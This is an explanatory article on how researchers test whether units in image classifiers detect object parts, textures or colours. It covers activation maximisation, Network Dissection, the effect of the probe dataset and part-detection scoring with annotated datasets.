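# Testing whether feature detectors in image classifiers respond to the parts of objects

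## What it means to call a unit a part detector

An image classifier is a model that takes in a photograph and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as "car", "cow" or "tabby cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Researchers who study these networks often give single components of the chain names such as "wheel detector", "fur texture detector" or "yellow detector". Such components are called feature detectors because each supposedly responds to one recognisable visual property. Each name is a hypothesis about what makes the component's value go up, and the hypothesis that a component detects a part of an object combines several claims that need separate evidence.

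### From pixels to class scores

The convolutional network is the older of the two main designs. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and replaces any negative result with zero. The results form an activation map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network whose first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to an image of 224 by 224. A step called pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 values. The second layer's filters slide over those maps, the third layer's filters slide over the second layer's maps, and the maps get coarser with depth.

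A unit is one scalar-valued component of a network, such as one of these filters together with its map. It "fires" at a position when its value there is high. AlexNet, the 2012 network used in much of the early research, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, each with a 13-by-13 map.

How do maps become class scores? In networks that simply add up each map at the end, the step is short enough to write down, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, did. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$ in the last convolutional layer, and let $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$ be the total over its map. The score of class $c$ is then

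$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

where the weight $w_k^c$ fixes how much unit $k$ counts for or against class $c$. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Setting unit $k$ to zero therefore lowers the score of class $c$ by exactly $w_k^c F_k$. AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network have further layers between the last maps and the scores, and there no such simple sum holds.

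The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect one value of its activation map. It grows from layer to layer, and by the end of AlexNet it is 195 pixels across, which is most of the image. The effective receptive field, the region that affects the value in practice, is smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it by pasting small random patches at about 5,000 positions on each image and recording where the patch changed the unit's value. For an AlexNet trained on object classes, the effective field was about 70 pixels across, roughly an eighth of the theoretical area. Even a field of that size, centred on a car's wheel, can easily include the wheel arch and some road.

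The newer design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in their smallest model), and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a dozen or more layers. In each layer, an operation called attention replaces every patch's vector with a mixture of information from all the patches, weighted by a learned measure of how well they match, and a small network then processes each patch's vector separately. The layers also process one extra vector, the class token, alongside the patches, and the network computes the class scores from the token's final state.

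One entry of the patch vectors can serve as a unit. Its 196 values, laid out on the 14-by-14 grid of patches, form an activation map. But a receptive field no longer limits what each value can depend on, because attention can reach across the whole image from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some of the parallel attention operations in the lowest layers draw on most of the image, while others stay local. A high value at the patch over a wheel may therefore reflect things on the far side of the photograph.

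### Parts and textures

A semantic part is a region of an object that people recognise and name, such as a wheel, an ear or a wing. A texture is a repeated local surface pattern, such as fur or mesh. A tyre is part of a wheel and also has a texture, its tread.

The only training signal for a classifier is the class label, so it can learn any pattern that helps to tell the classes apart, whether or not that pattern is a semantic part. In their study of scene networks, Zhou and colleagues pointed out that the eyes, nose and mouth are functional parts of a face that have names, and that the pieces useful for recognition might be different. For example, the lower half of a wheel with a strip of road beneath it would be a good clue to a car, though it has no name.

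### Four claims in one label

Suppose that someone examines a unit in the last convolutional layer of a classifier, looks up the car photographs on which it fires most strongly, and finds a wheel under the peak of the activation map every time. The natural label is "wheel detector". Anyone who uses that label may be claiming any or all of the following:

1. Coverage: the unit fires on most wheels.
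2. Exclusivity: it fires on little else.
3. Form: it fires because of the wheel's shape, the round outline and the arrangement of rim, spokes and hub, and not because of the wheel's dark colour, its rubber texture or its place low in the image.
4. Dependence: the score for "car" depends on the unit.

A unit can easily have high coverage without exclusivity. Suppose a probe dataset, the set of labelled images used to examine the unit, contains 1,000 wheels and 100,000 other regions. A unit that fires on 900 of the wheels and 2 per cent of the other regions has excellent coverage, yet 2,000 of its 2,900 firings are on something other than a wheel. Even so, its 60 strongest firings might all be on wheels. Conversely, a unit that fires only on spoked wheels seen exactly from the side could be right every time but miss most of the wheels in the dataset.

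Real units can miss instances of what they seem to detect, and they can also fire on other things. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) tested how well AlexNet's units detect annotated parts. For many parts, a set of units covered most instances but also fired often elsewhere. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) studied whole objects and measured each unit's hit rate (the share of a class's images on which it fires) separately from its false-alarm rate (the share of all other images on which it fires). The most selective units in AlexNet had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. These figures do not apply directly to parts, because a wheel can appear in an image of any class, but testing a part detector also requires measuring both rates.

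Whether a unit appears to respond to only one part also depends on which images one looks at. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe a unit that fires on wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats. They suspect that these parts share a stimulus that people are not aware of. Someone who looked only at the car images could call the unit a wheel detector. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a different unit, which fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out a common stimulus for this unit because images optimised to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things.

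Form is harder to establish, because a unit can have perfect coverage and exclusivity on a set of car photographs and still respond to something other than shape. In ordinary street scenes, tyres are dark, made of rubber and near the ground. A unit that responds to the tread will fire on a flat sheet of tyre rubber but not on a wooden cartwheel, and a dataset of cars contains neither. A unit can also meet the form claim but fail exclusivity, since one that responds to a round outline with spokes will also fire on a ship's helm.

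A unit's response can also depend on position in the image, and the two designs differ in how this happens. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so its response depends on position mostly through the surroundings, such as bodywork above and road below. A vision transformer receives position directly, in the vectors added to the patches. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that cropping photographs to the object, as in the training of their main network, puts a given part at a fairly stable position across images, which makes "wheel" and "bottom corner of the crop" harder to tell apart.

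Dependence is a claim about what happens downstream of the unit, and none of the other three claims implies it. In the sum above, a unit could detect wheels perfectly and still have a weight of zero for "car". In the vision transformer, the class scores come from the class token alone, so the patch vectors that leave the last layer affect no score, even if one of their entries outlines the wheels accurately. Conversely, a unit that responds only to dark rubber may have a large weight for "car", in which case the car score depends on it even though calling it a wheel detector would be wrong.

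Zeiler and Fergus found a related mismatch in a photograph of a car. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded both the strongest unit in the top convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. The strongest unit responded to the lettering on the car, but the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. Explaining the decision by the strongest unit would therefore have identified the wrong feature. But the test does not show which units the wheel acted through, and the class probability may depend on wheels without depending on any one wheel unit.

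### The first claims came from looking at pictures

The idea that units detect parts spread through two papers that appeared online in late 2013 and at conferences in 2014. In one, Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected units in each layer and found each unit's nine strongest activations over a held-out set of photographs. They then ran the network's operations in reverse from each activation to recover the image structure that had caused it. The results showed textures such as mesh in the third layer, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

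The other paper was *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score of one class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. They also computed which pixels of a given photograph would change the class score most if altered slightly. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues cite both papers as having suggested that semantic parts emerge in these networks. The second paper is only loosely connected to that idea, because Simonyan and colleagues visualised class scores rather than hidden units and made no explicit claim about part detectors.

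Zeiler and Fergus went beyond visual inspection by masking the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five frontal photographs of dogs and comparing how a layer's features changed from dog to dog. In the fifth layer, their measure of inconsistency was between 0.067 and 0.079 when they masked an eye or the nose, and 0.107 when they masked random places. This is decent evidence, though from a very small sample, that the layer as a whole treats corresponding parts alike, but it does not show that any particular unit detects eyes.

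A unit's nine strongest activations could not establish that it detects wheels, because they leave out the wheels it missed and its weaker responses to other things. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest this may explain the early optimism. In their study, more parts seemed to have a matching unit when human judges saw only the ten strongest images per object class than when the test counted every instance of a part and every false alarm.

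In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) replaced the single unit with a random weighted mixture of all the units in a layer. The images that maximised the mixture looked just as coherent as the sets for real units. The comparison was made by eye, so it cannot show that units and random mixtures are equally good detectors, but it does mean that nine images of wheels are not enough to show that a unit is special.

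Finally, a viewer supplies the label and tends to name the object in the middle of the patch. The top patches for one of Zeiler and Fergus's fifth-layer units seemed to have little in common until reverse projection showed that the unit responded to grass in the background. The danger is greater with the wheel unit, because its patches have an obvious feature in common and nobody has a reason to look further. Olah and colleagues remark that people in this debate lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector. They assembled seven kinds of evidence for units that detect curves, including tests with curves drawn at controlled angles and an examination of the weights feeding into the unit. A convincing wheel without rubber or road is harder to make than a curve on a plain background, and they concede that some of their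 methods become laborious for such higher-level features.

### Photographs with labelled parts

Testing coverage and exclusivity takes photographs in which people have marked where the parts are. Three collections supply most of them here:

- PASCAL-Part, from Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), *Detect What You Can*, adds an outline mask for each part to the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard set with 20 object classes.
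- CUB-200-2011, often called CUB birds, has nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species and marks parts such as the beak and wings with single points instead of masks.
- PartImageNet++, from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), has 406,364 part masks on 100 photographs for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection on which most of the classifiers in question were trained.

People choose which parts each dataset labels. For PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues took part names from the Wikidata knowledge base where it had them and otherwise asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the whole animal is labelled as one part. PASCAL-Part has no mask for a car's door handle, so a test on that dataset would not identify a unit as a part detector even if it detected door handles perfectly. Every photograph in PartImageNet++ comes from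 ImageNet's training set, so a classifier trained on ImageNet would have its units tested on images it was trained on.

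## How units are labelled as texture, colour or part detectors

Researchers label a unit in three main ways. They can collect the photographs that activate it most, synthesise an image that activates it even more, or compare its activation map with regions that people have labelled. Each method can produce a plausible but wrong label, but the typical errors differ.

### Collecting the strongest images

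To find a unit's strongest images, a researcher runs a probe dataset through the classifier, reduces each of the unit's activation maps to a single number and sorts the images by that number. The number can be the map's maximum or its average, and the choice matters for parts. Suppose a unit in a vision transformer has an activation of 10 on the four patches over a wheel and zero on the other 192. Its average is about 0.2. A photograph of bare tarmac on which the unit has an activation of 1 everywhere ranks higher by average, although the unit responds ten times as strongly to the wheel.

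*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still uses averaging. It takes 50,000 images from an image generator and selects the 20 with the highest average activation for a unit. It then uses a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and answers in text) to assess whether a single visual feature explains all 20, based on the images and heat maps of where the unit fires.

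In earlier work, people labelled the units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), three raters looked at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, and each wrote a short phrase and a confidence score. The unit's description was the phrase most raters chose or, if they disagreed, the one with the highest confidence score.

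The images that activate a unit most strongly carry information about what it responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people the photographs that activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the new photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The result is therefore little evidence about the large middle range of activations, and Borowski and colleagues warn that extreme images can miss a feature that drives the unit to, say, 70 per cent of its maximum.

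The images that activate a unit most strongly can also share something the unit does not respond to. If cats often sit in cartons in the probe dataset, many of the top images for a carton unit will contain cats, and a viewer or a language model may well label it a cat detector. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also describes spiderweb units that are labelled "spider".

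### Synthesising an image

The second method constructs an image instead of searching for one. Let $a(x)$ be the unit's activation on an image $x$. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,],$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images, called the regulariser, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the quantity in brackets, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits the method to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Simonyan and colleagues applied the same idea to class scores.

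Without a regulariser, the search tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. *SALVE* (2025) combines several common remedies. It penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), and it randomly transforms the image before each step to remove patterns that work only at one exact alignment. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a newer method, which treats the image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave and lets the search change only how the waves line up. This keeps the result closer to a natural photograph.

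The regulariser therefore determines part of what the picture looks like. This makes it harder to tell whether a unit responds to texture or to shape, because total variation penalises sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and fine textures such as fur and mesh consist of such changes. A strong penalty can make a texture unit's image look smoother and more like an object than it should.

Borowski and colleagues also ran their guessing task with synthesised images. Participants reached 82 per cent, well above chance but ten points below the result with ordinary photographs, and they were slower and less confident. They also did worse with synthesised images when they saw only one reference image (65 per cent against 73). Newer methods aim to produce more recognisable images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), for example, guides the search with statistics from real images to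 avoid the artefacts and repeated patterns of older results.

Making a unit's synthesised picture more recognisable does not necessarily make it a more accurate guide to what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) took a unit that responds to feathers and a unit that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. A new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is synthesised. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut. When they replaced every unit of the last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a different network, they used another method to make all 512 units of a layer yield nearly the same picture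 without changing the network's accuracy.

Ordinary research networks are not deliberately altered in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one. They synthesised an image for each class unit in the last layer, fed it back in and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those from real photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations from synthesised images resembled those from real photographs of the class about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthesised image can therefore strongly activate a class unit while producing different activations from real photographs in earlier layers. The test covered only class units, because their correct meaning is known, so it does not directly measure how misleading a synthesised image would be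 for a hidden unit, such as a wheel detector.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, the images that activate a unit most and least do not determine how it responds to other images, even if both activation values are known. Another function always exists that shares those two images and values but behaves quite differently elsewhere. Without further knowledge of the network, the best guaranteed prediction for any new photograph is therefore the midpoint between the two values, whatever the photograph shows. The 82 per cent that Borowski and colleagues measured is consistent with this proof, because real units are not worst cases and the guessing task used only extreme photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it. For example, a synthesised image full of spoked circles is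 a good reason to test a unit on wheels, but only the test can show whether the label is right.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels units by calculation instead of by a human viewer's judgement. It measures how well each unit marks out the pixels that belong to each concept in a large labelled dataset.

The dataset is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". It merges five existing collections, including PASCAL-Part and a set of texture photographs, and contains six types of label:

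| Type | Number of labels | Average images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

People made most of the masks, and a program assigned the colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The part label is just "leg" because Bau and colleagues dropped distinctions such as "left" and "front" when they merged the collections.

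For each unit $k$, the method then works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the classifier and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's values exceed, counting every position in every map.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label masks, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the active region $M_k(x)$.
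5. For every concept $c$, compare the active region with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label $c$, using the intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the area that either region covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

6. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

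The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit has 1,000 active pixels, the dataset has 2,000 wheel pixels, and 120 pixels are in both sets. The union is 1,000 + 2,000 − 120 = 2,880 pixels, and the IoU is 120 / 2,880, or 0.042. The unit passes as a wheel detector although 88 per cent of its active pixels are off the wheel and it covers only 6 per cent of the wheel pixels. Bau and colleagues chose 0.04 for comparing whole networks, and report that the ranking of networks stays the same at other cut-offs. This is a good reason to trust the comparison, but it does not make 0.04 a sensible standard for labelling a single unit.

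The same cut-off can be too strict for a small part. The IoU is at most the smaller region's area divided by the larger's, because the shared area cannot exceed the smaller region and the union cannot be less than the larger. If the unit above responded to eyes, and the dataset had only 30 eye pixels, then 1,000 active pixels could give an IoU of at most 30 / 1,000, or 0.03, even if they included every eye, so the unit would fail. Firing more narrowly would not help, because step 2 fixes the share of values that count as active. The coarse grid adds to the problem. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, one value of the 13-by-13 map corresponds to a square about 17 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, or nearly 300 pixels in area. An eye 8 pixels wide covers about 64 pixels, so an active region the size of one grid square would have an IoU of about 0.2 even if it were centred on the eye.

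A unit can match a texture label much more easily than a part label. A texture label covers the whole image, so an active region anywhere in a photograph of chequered cloth counts as a hit for "chequered", whereas an active region counts as a hit for a part only if it lies on that part.

The texture and part scores are also computed on different sets of images. Not every collection in Broden has every type of label, so the sums for a concept include only images with at least one label of the same type. The texture score therefore excludes the unit's responses to photographs without texture labels, and the part score excludes its responses to texture photographs without part labels. A unit could fire on wheels in street scenes and on wire mesh in the texture collection without lowering either score. Step 6 then picks the higher score, although the two are not directly comparable.

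### What the labels showed

The main finding was that colours and textures dominate the labels of early layers, while more object and part labels appear in later ones. Zhou and colleagues reported the counts for an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The counts include only units that human raters found interpretable. The last column gives the share of Network Dissection's labels that raters accepted as a description of most of the unit's strongest patches.

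| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 71% |

The progression from textures to objects is clear, though the number of texture units rises up to the fourth layer. In the last layer, only 16 units have part labels, compared with 114 that have object labels, perhaps partly because the network was trained on scenes, which consist of objects.

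The 71 per cent for the last layer covers only the 194 interpretable units, so the accepted labels belong to about 138 of the layer's 256 units. The raters also saw only each unit's strongest patches, so they could not judge what it missed. In the last layer they accepted 75 per cent of the part labels and 67 per cent of the colour labels, but only 39 per cent of the texture labels. They accepted 96 per cent of the phrases that people wrote for the texture units. The raters could evidently recognise textures, so the problem was the labels. Broden's 47 texture names may be too few, and a test that accepts a hit anywhere in the image may be too easy to pass.

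Some of the disagreements are about whether a unit detects a part or a texture. Network Dissection labelled one unit in the fourth layer "chequered", a texture, but people saw windows. It labelled another "crosswalk", which Broden counts as a part, but people saw horizontal lines. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit with the texture label "swirly" looked to people like a detector of round things. The method and the raters agreed on a unit in the last layer of the same network, which both labelled a wheel detector.

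Retraining provides more evidence that a unit labelled as an object detector may be responding to a colour or texture. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued its training on Places and followed the labels of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. The label changed for 117 of them. In 31 of those cases the old and new concepts had a similar texture, in 18 a similar colour and in 47 a similar shape. One unit began as a detector of white dogs and ended as a detector of waterfalls, with the labels "white" and "crystalline" in between. The unit may always have responded mostly to something white and streaky, but the labels are not enough to confirm this, since retraining also changes the weights.

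In a separate experiment, Bau and colleagues tested numerically whether single units are the right things to label. Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference by eye between real units and random mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, using a rotation, which loses no information and which the next layer can undo exactly. The number of unique detectors, meaning distinct concepts matched by at least one unit, fell by 80 per cent. Repeating the rotation ten times on each of two networks also gave large drops.

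The units of a trained network match named concepts far better than random mixtures of units do. Zhou and colleagues also found a likely reason why the comparison by eye had missed this difference. The strongest patches of some mixtures look highly consistent (a row of heads, for instance), but their IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit. The mixtures still had about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original units, so an IoU above 0.04 does not prove that training gave a unit a special role.

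### The label depends on the probe dataset

Network Dissection can only choose among the labels that its dataset contains, and it can only observe the unit on the images in that dataset. How much this matters became clear when Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 units of one scene classifier twice. They used two of Broden's own sources, ADE20k, which consists mostly of scenes, and Pascal, which has more animals and vehicles. For 60 of the 123 units, the two labels were very different. In the examples below, the first two units got the same or a similar concept from both datasets, and the last three got unrelated ones:

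| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |

All of these labels pass the 0.04 cut-off. But when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each dataset's labels on the other dataset, the labels usually scored below 0.04. The labels therefore probably differ because the datasets contain different things, not because units such as 239 detect both pool tables and horses. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. If a unit responds to a shape or texture that several objects share, its label will be whichever of those objects appears most often in the dataset.

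*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports an extreme case. It examined the strongest activations of a bird-species classifier on ADE20k, which has masks but few birds. One of the best-matching concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, eight times the usual cut-off, although the network's training set of birds contains nothing of the kind. A label with a high IoU can therefore accurately describe where a unit fires on unfamiliar photographs and still be useless as an account of what the unit does on birds.

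Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. For a long time, this was hard to do for parts because few datasets had part masks. PartImageNet++ makes it possible for ImageNet classifiers, though only with images from the training set.

### Labels made of several concepts

A single word may also be too simple to describe what a unit does. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) label units with formulas that join concepts using AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts with the best single concepts, extends each with one more term, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU and repeats.

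On the last layer of a scene classifier, the average IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-term formula for that unit reached 0.17 and listed baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, which showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general. Another unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The unit seems to respond to a pattern that is neither an object nor a named part, and a single-word label would have hidden this.

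Part of the gain in IoU is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the short ones. The scores also remain low. If the active and labelled regions are equal in size, an IoU of 0.099 means that 18 per cent of each lies inside the other. The search can also miss better formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula under the same rules, and compares it with the earlier search. When concepts overlapped, as "wheel" and "car" do, 10 to 40 per cent of the earlier formulas were not the best available.

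All these labels describe only the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations into several ranges and found a formula for each. This gives a more complete account of the unit, but one that is harder to read than a simple label such as "wheel detector". *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that the method produces 15 concepts per unit, which interact in complicated ways.

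### Labels without a fixed list

Most recent methods drop the fixed list of concepts and let a language model propose the label, though many of them still start from the oldest evidence, the images that activate the unit most strongly. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a label in rounds. It begins with ImageNet class names on which the unit scores well, plus a few random ones. A language model receives these names and their scores and suggests a new concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of that concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, *LINE* selects the concept with the highest score.

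For one unit, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting", which scored higher. Across the units tested, about a quarter of the winning labels were not in the starting list, so a fixed vocabulary would have missed them.

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how well each unit separates generated pictures of its label from other images, and LINE's labels also beat those of three older methods on this measure. They note that the measure fails some of the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), and that LINE and the measure use the same image generator. So they added a test on real photographs, which correlates a unit's activation with how well its label fits each image. LINE still came first on average, but its correlation was only about 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match, so even the best available labels predict very little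 of what a unit does on ordinary photographs.

LINE also has a weakness with parts, because it averages the activation map into a single number and the score therefore does not depend on where the unit fires. Generated photographs of cars normally include wheels, so a wheel unit will fire on them as well as on photographs of wheels. Whether "car" or "wheel" scores higher can then depend on how the generator frames the picture. Cropping the images to the active region might help, but Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that crops are why one of the older methods did badly. The crops are hard to interpret, and the captioning model gives them vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures".

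Bouanani and colleagues address a different problem, which is that a strong image may show a cat in a carton when the unit responds only to the carton. They use a separate vision model to pair each strong image with the most similar image that gives below-average activation, which might show a cat on a sofa. They then give both sets to a vision-language model, which has to name what only the strong images contain, in this case "carton". The method works only if suitable partners exist. For a wheel unit, these would be photographs of cars without visible wheels, or of road surface without cars.

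In other systems, the language model works only from text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), one model captions image patches, and another writes the label from the captions and the activation for each. The labels describe latents, which are entries in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a classifier's activations as a few active entries. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses an agent that can run up to 25 rounds of experiments on a unit before answering. In one version, the reasoning model receives a written summary of the unit's top four images instead of the images themselves, because they do not fit into its input. If the caption mentions a car but not the tread of its tyres, the model cannot recover the texture from the text.

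La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method keeps Network Dissection's comparison of regions, which matters most for parts. The user writes a list of concepts, a segmentation model (a model that assigns each pixel to one of the listed concepts) draws the masks, and the usual search finds the formula with the highest IoU. On ADE20k, which also has human masks, the model's masks gave scores about as good as the human ones. The labels were less stable. For the strongest activations, only 56 per cent of the concepts were the same with both sets of masks, though many of the differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player".

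The gain is greatest where no masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin could now use bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts for the bird classifier. The 100 participants in their study rated the resulting concepts' relevance to the task at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the labels from ADE20k. Textures benefit less because current segmentation models mark patterns poorly, and some units that seemed to respond to a pattern were given the name of an object instead.

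Because users choose the vocabulary, they also partly decide what kind of detector a unit is labelled as. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled one unit of the bird classifier with different lists, at the same level of activation. A list of shapes, colours and species gave a label made of species and coloured birds, and a list of body parts gave a label made of parts. Both labels fit to some degree, since a bird's coloured patches are on its parts, and the IoU does not show which of the two the unit responds to.

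## Comparing detectors with annotated object parts

Network Dissection finds the concept that best fits a given unit. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead started from an annotated part, such as a cow's head, and looked for the unit that best detects it. This approach also reveals the parts that no unit detects.

They took their part annotations from PASCAL-Part, merged labels that differ only in position (all the wheels of a car became "car wheel"), and dropped parts that were tiny or had ten examples or fewer. This left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC. It is therefore not quite an ordinary image classifier, but they also tested ordinary classifiers.

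### From a peak to a box

To score a unit as a detector, one has to turn its activation map into a list of places where the part supposedly is. The procedure for one unit and one part was as follows:

1. Crop each photograph to the object, with a thin margin of background, and run the crop through the network.
2. Find every peak in the unit's activation map, meaning every position with a higher value than its neighbours. Each peak is a detection, however low its value, and the value is the detection's score.
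3. Draw a box around the receptive field of that peak.
4. Adjust the box with a regressor, a small formula that predicts where the part's edges are.
5. Remove near-duplicate boxes.
6. Count a detection as correct if its box and an annotated box of the part have an IoU of at least 0.4.

The regressor is necessary because receptive fields are large. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, before the final pooling step, the field is 163 pixels across. Even if a wheel 60 pixels across sits in the middle of it, the IoU is only 3,600 / 26,569, or 0.14. A square part would have to be about 103 pixels across to pass, which is nearly half the width of the crop.

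Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a separate regressor for each pair of unit and part. Its input $\gamma$ is a list of eleven numbers: the coordinates $(c_x, c_y)$ of the centre of the receptive field, and the nine activations in the 3-by-3 block around the peak. The new box has

$$x = c_x + w_x \cdot \gamma, \quad y = c_y + w_y \cdot \gamma, \quad \text{width} = w_w \cdot \gamma, \quad \text{height} = w_h \cdot \gamma,$$

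where each $w$ is a list of eleven fitted weights. The fit uses only peaks whose centre lies inside an annotated example of the part, and stronger peaks count for more.

The overlap rule is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size can be off sideways by 43 per cent of its width and still pass. The cut-off of 0.4 is not comparable with Network Dissection's 0.04, because it applies to a single box, while Network Dissection pools the pixels of the whole dataset.

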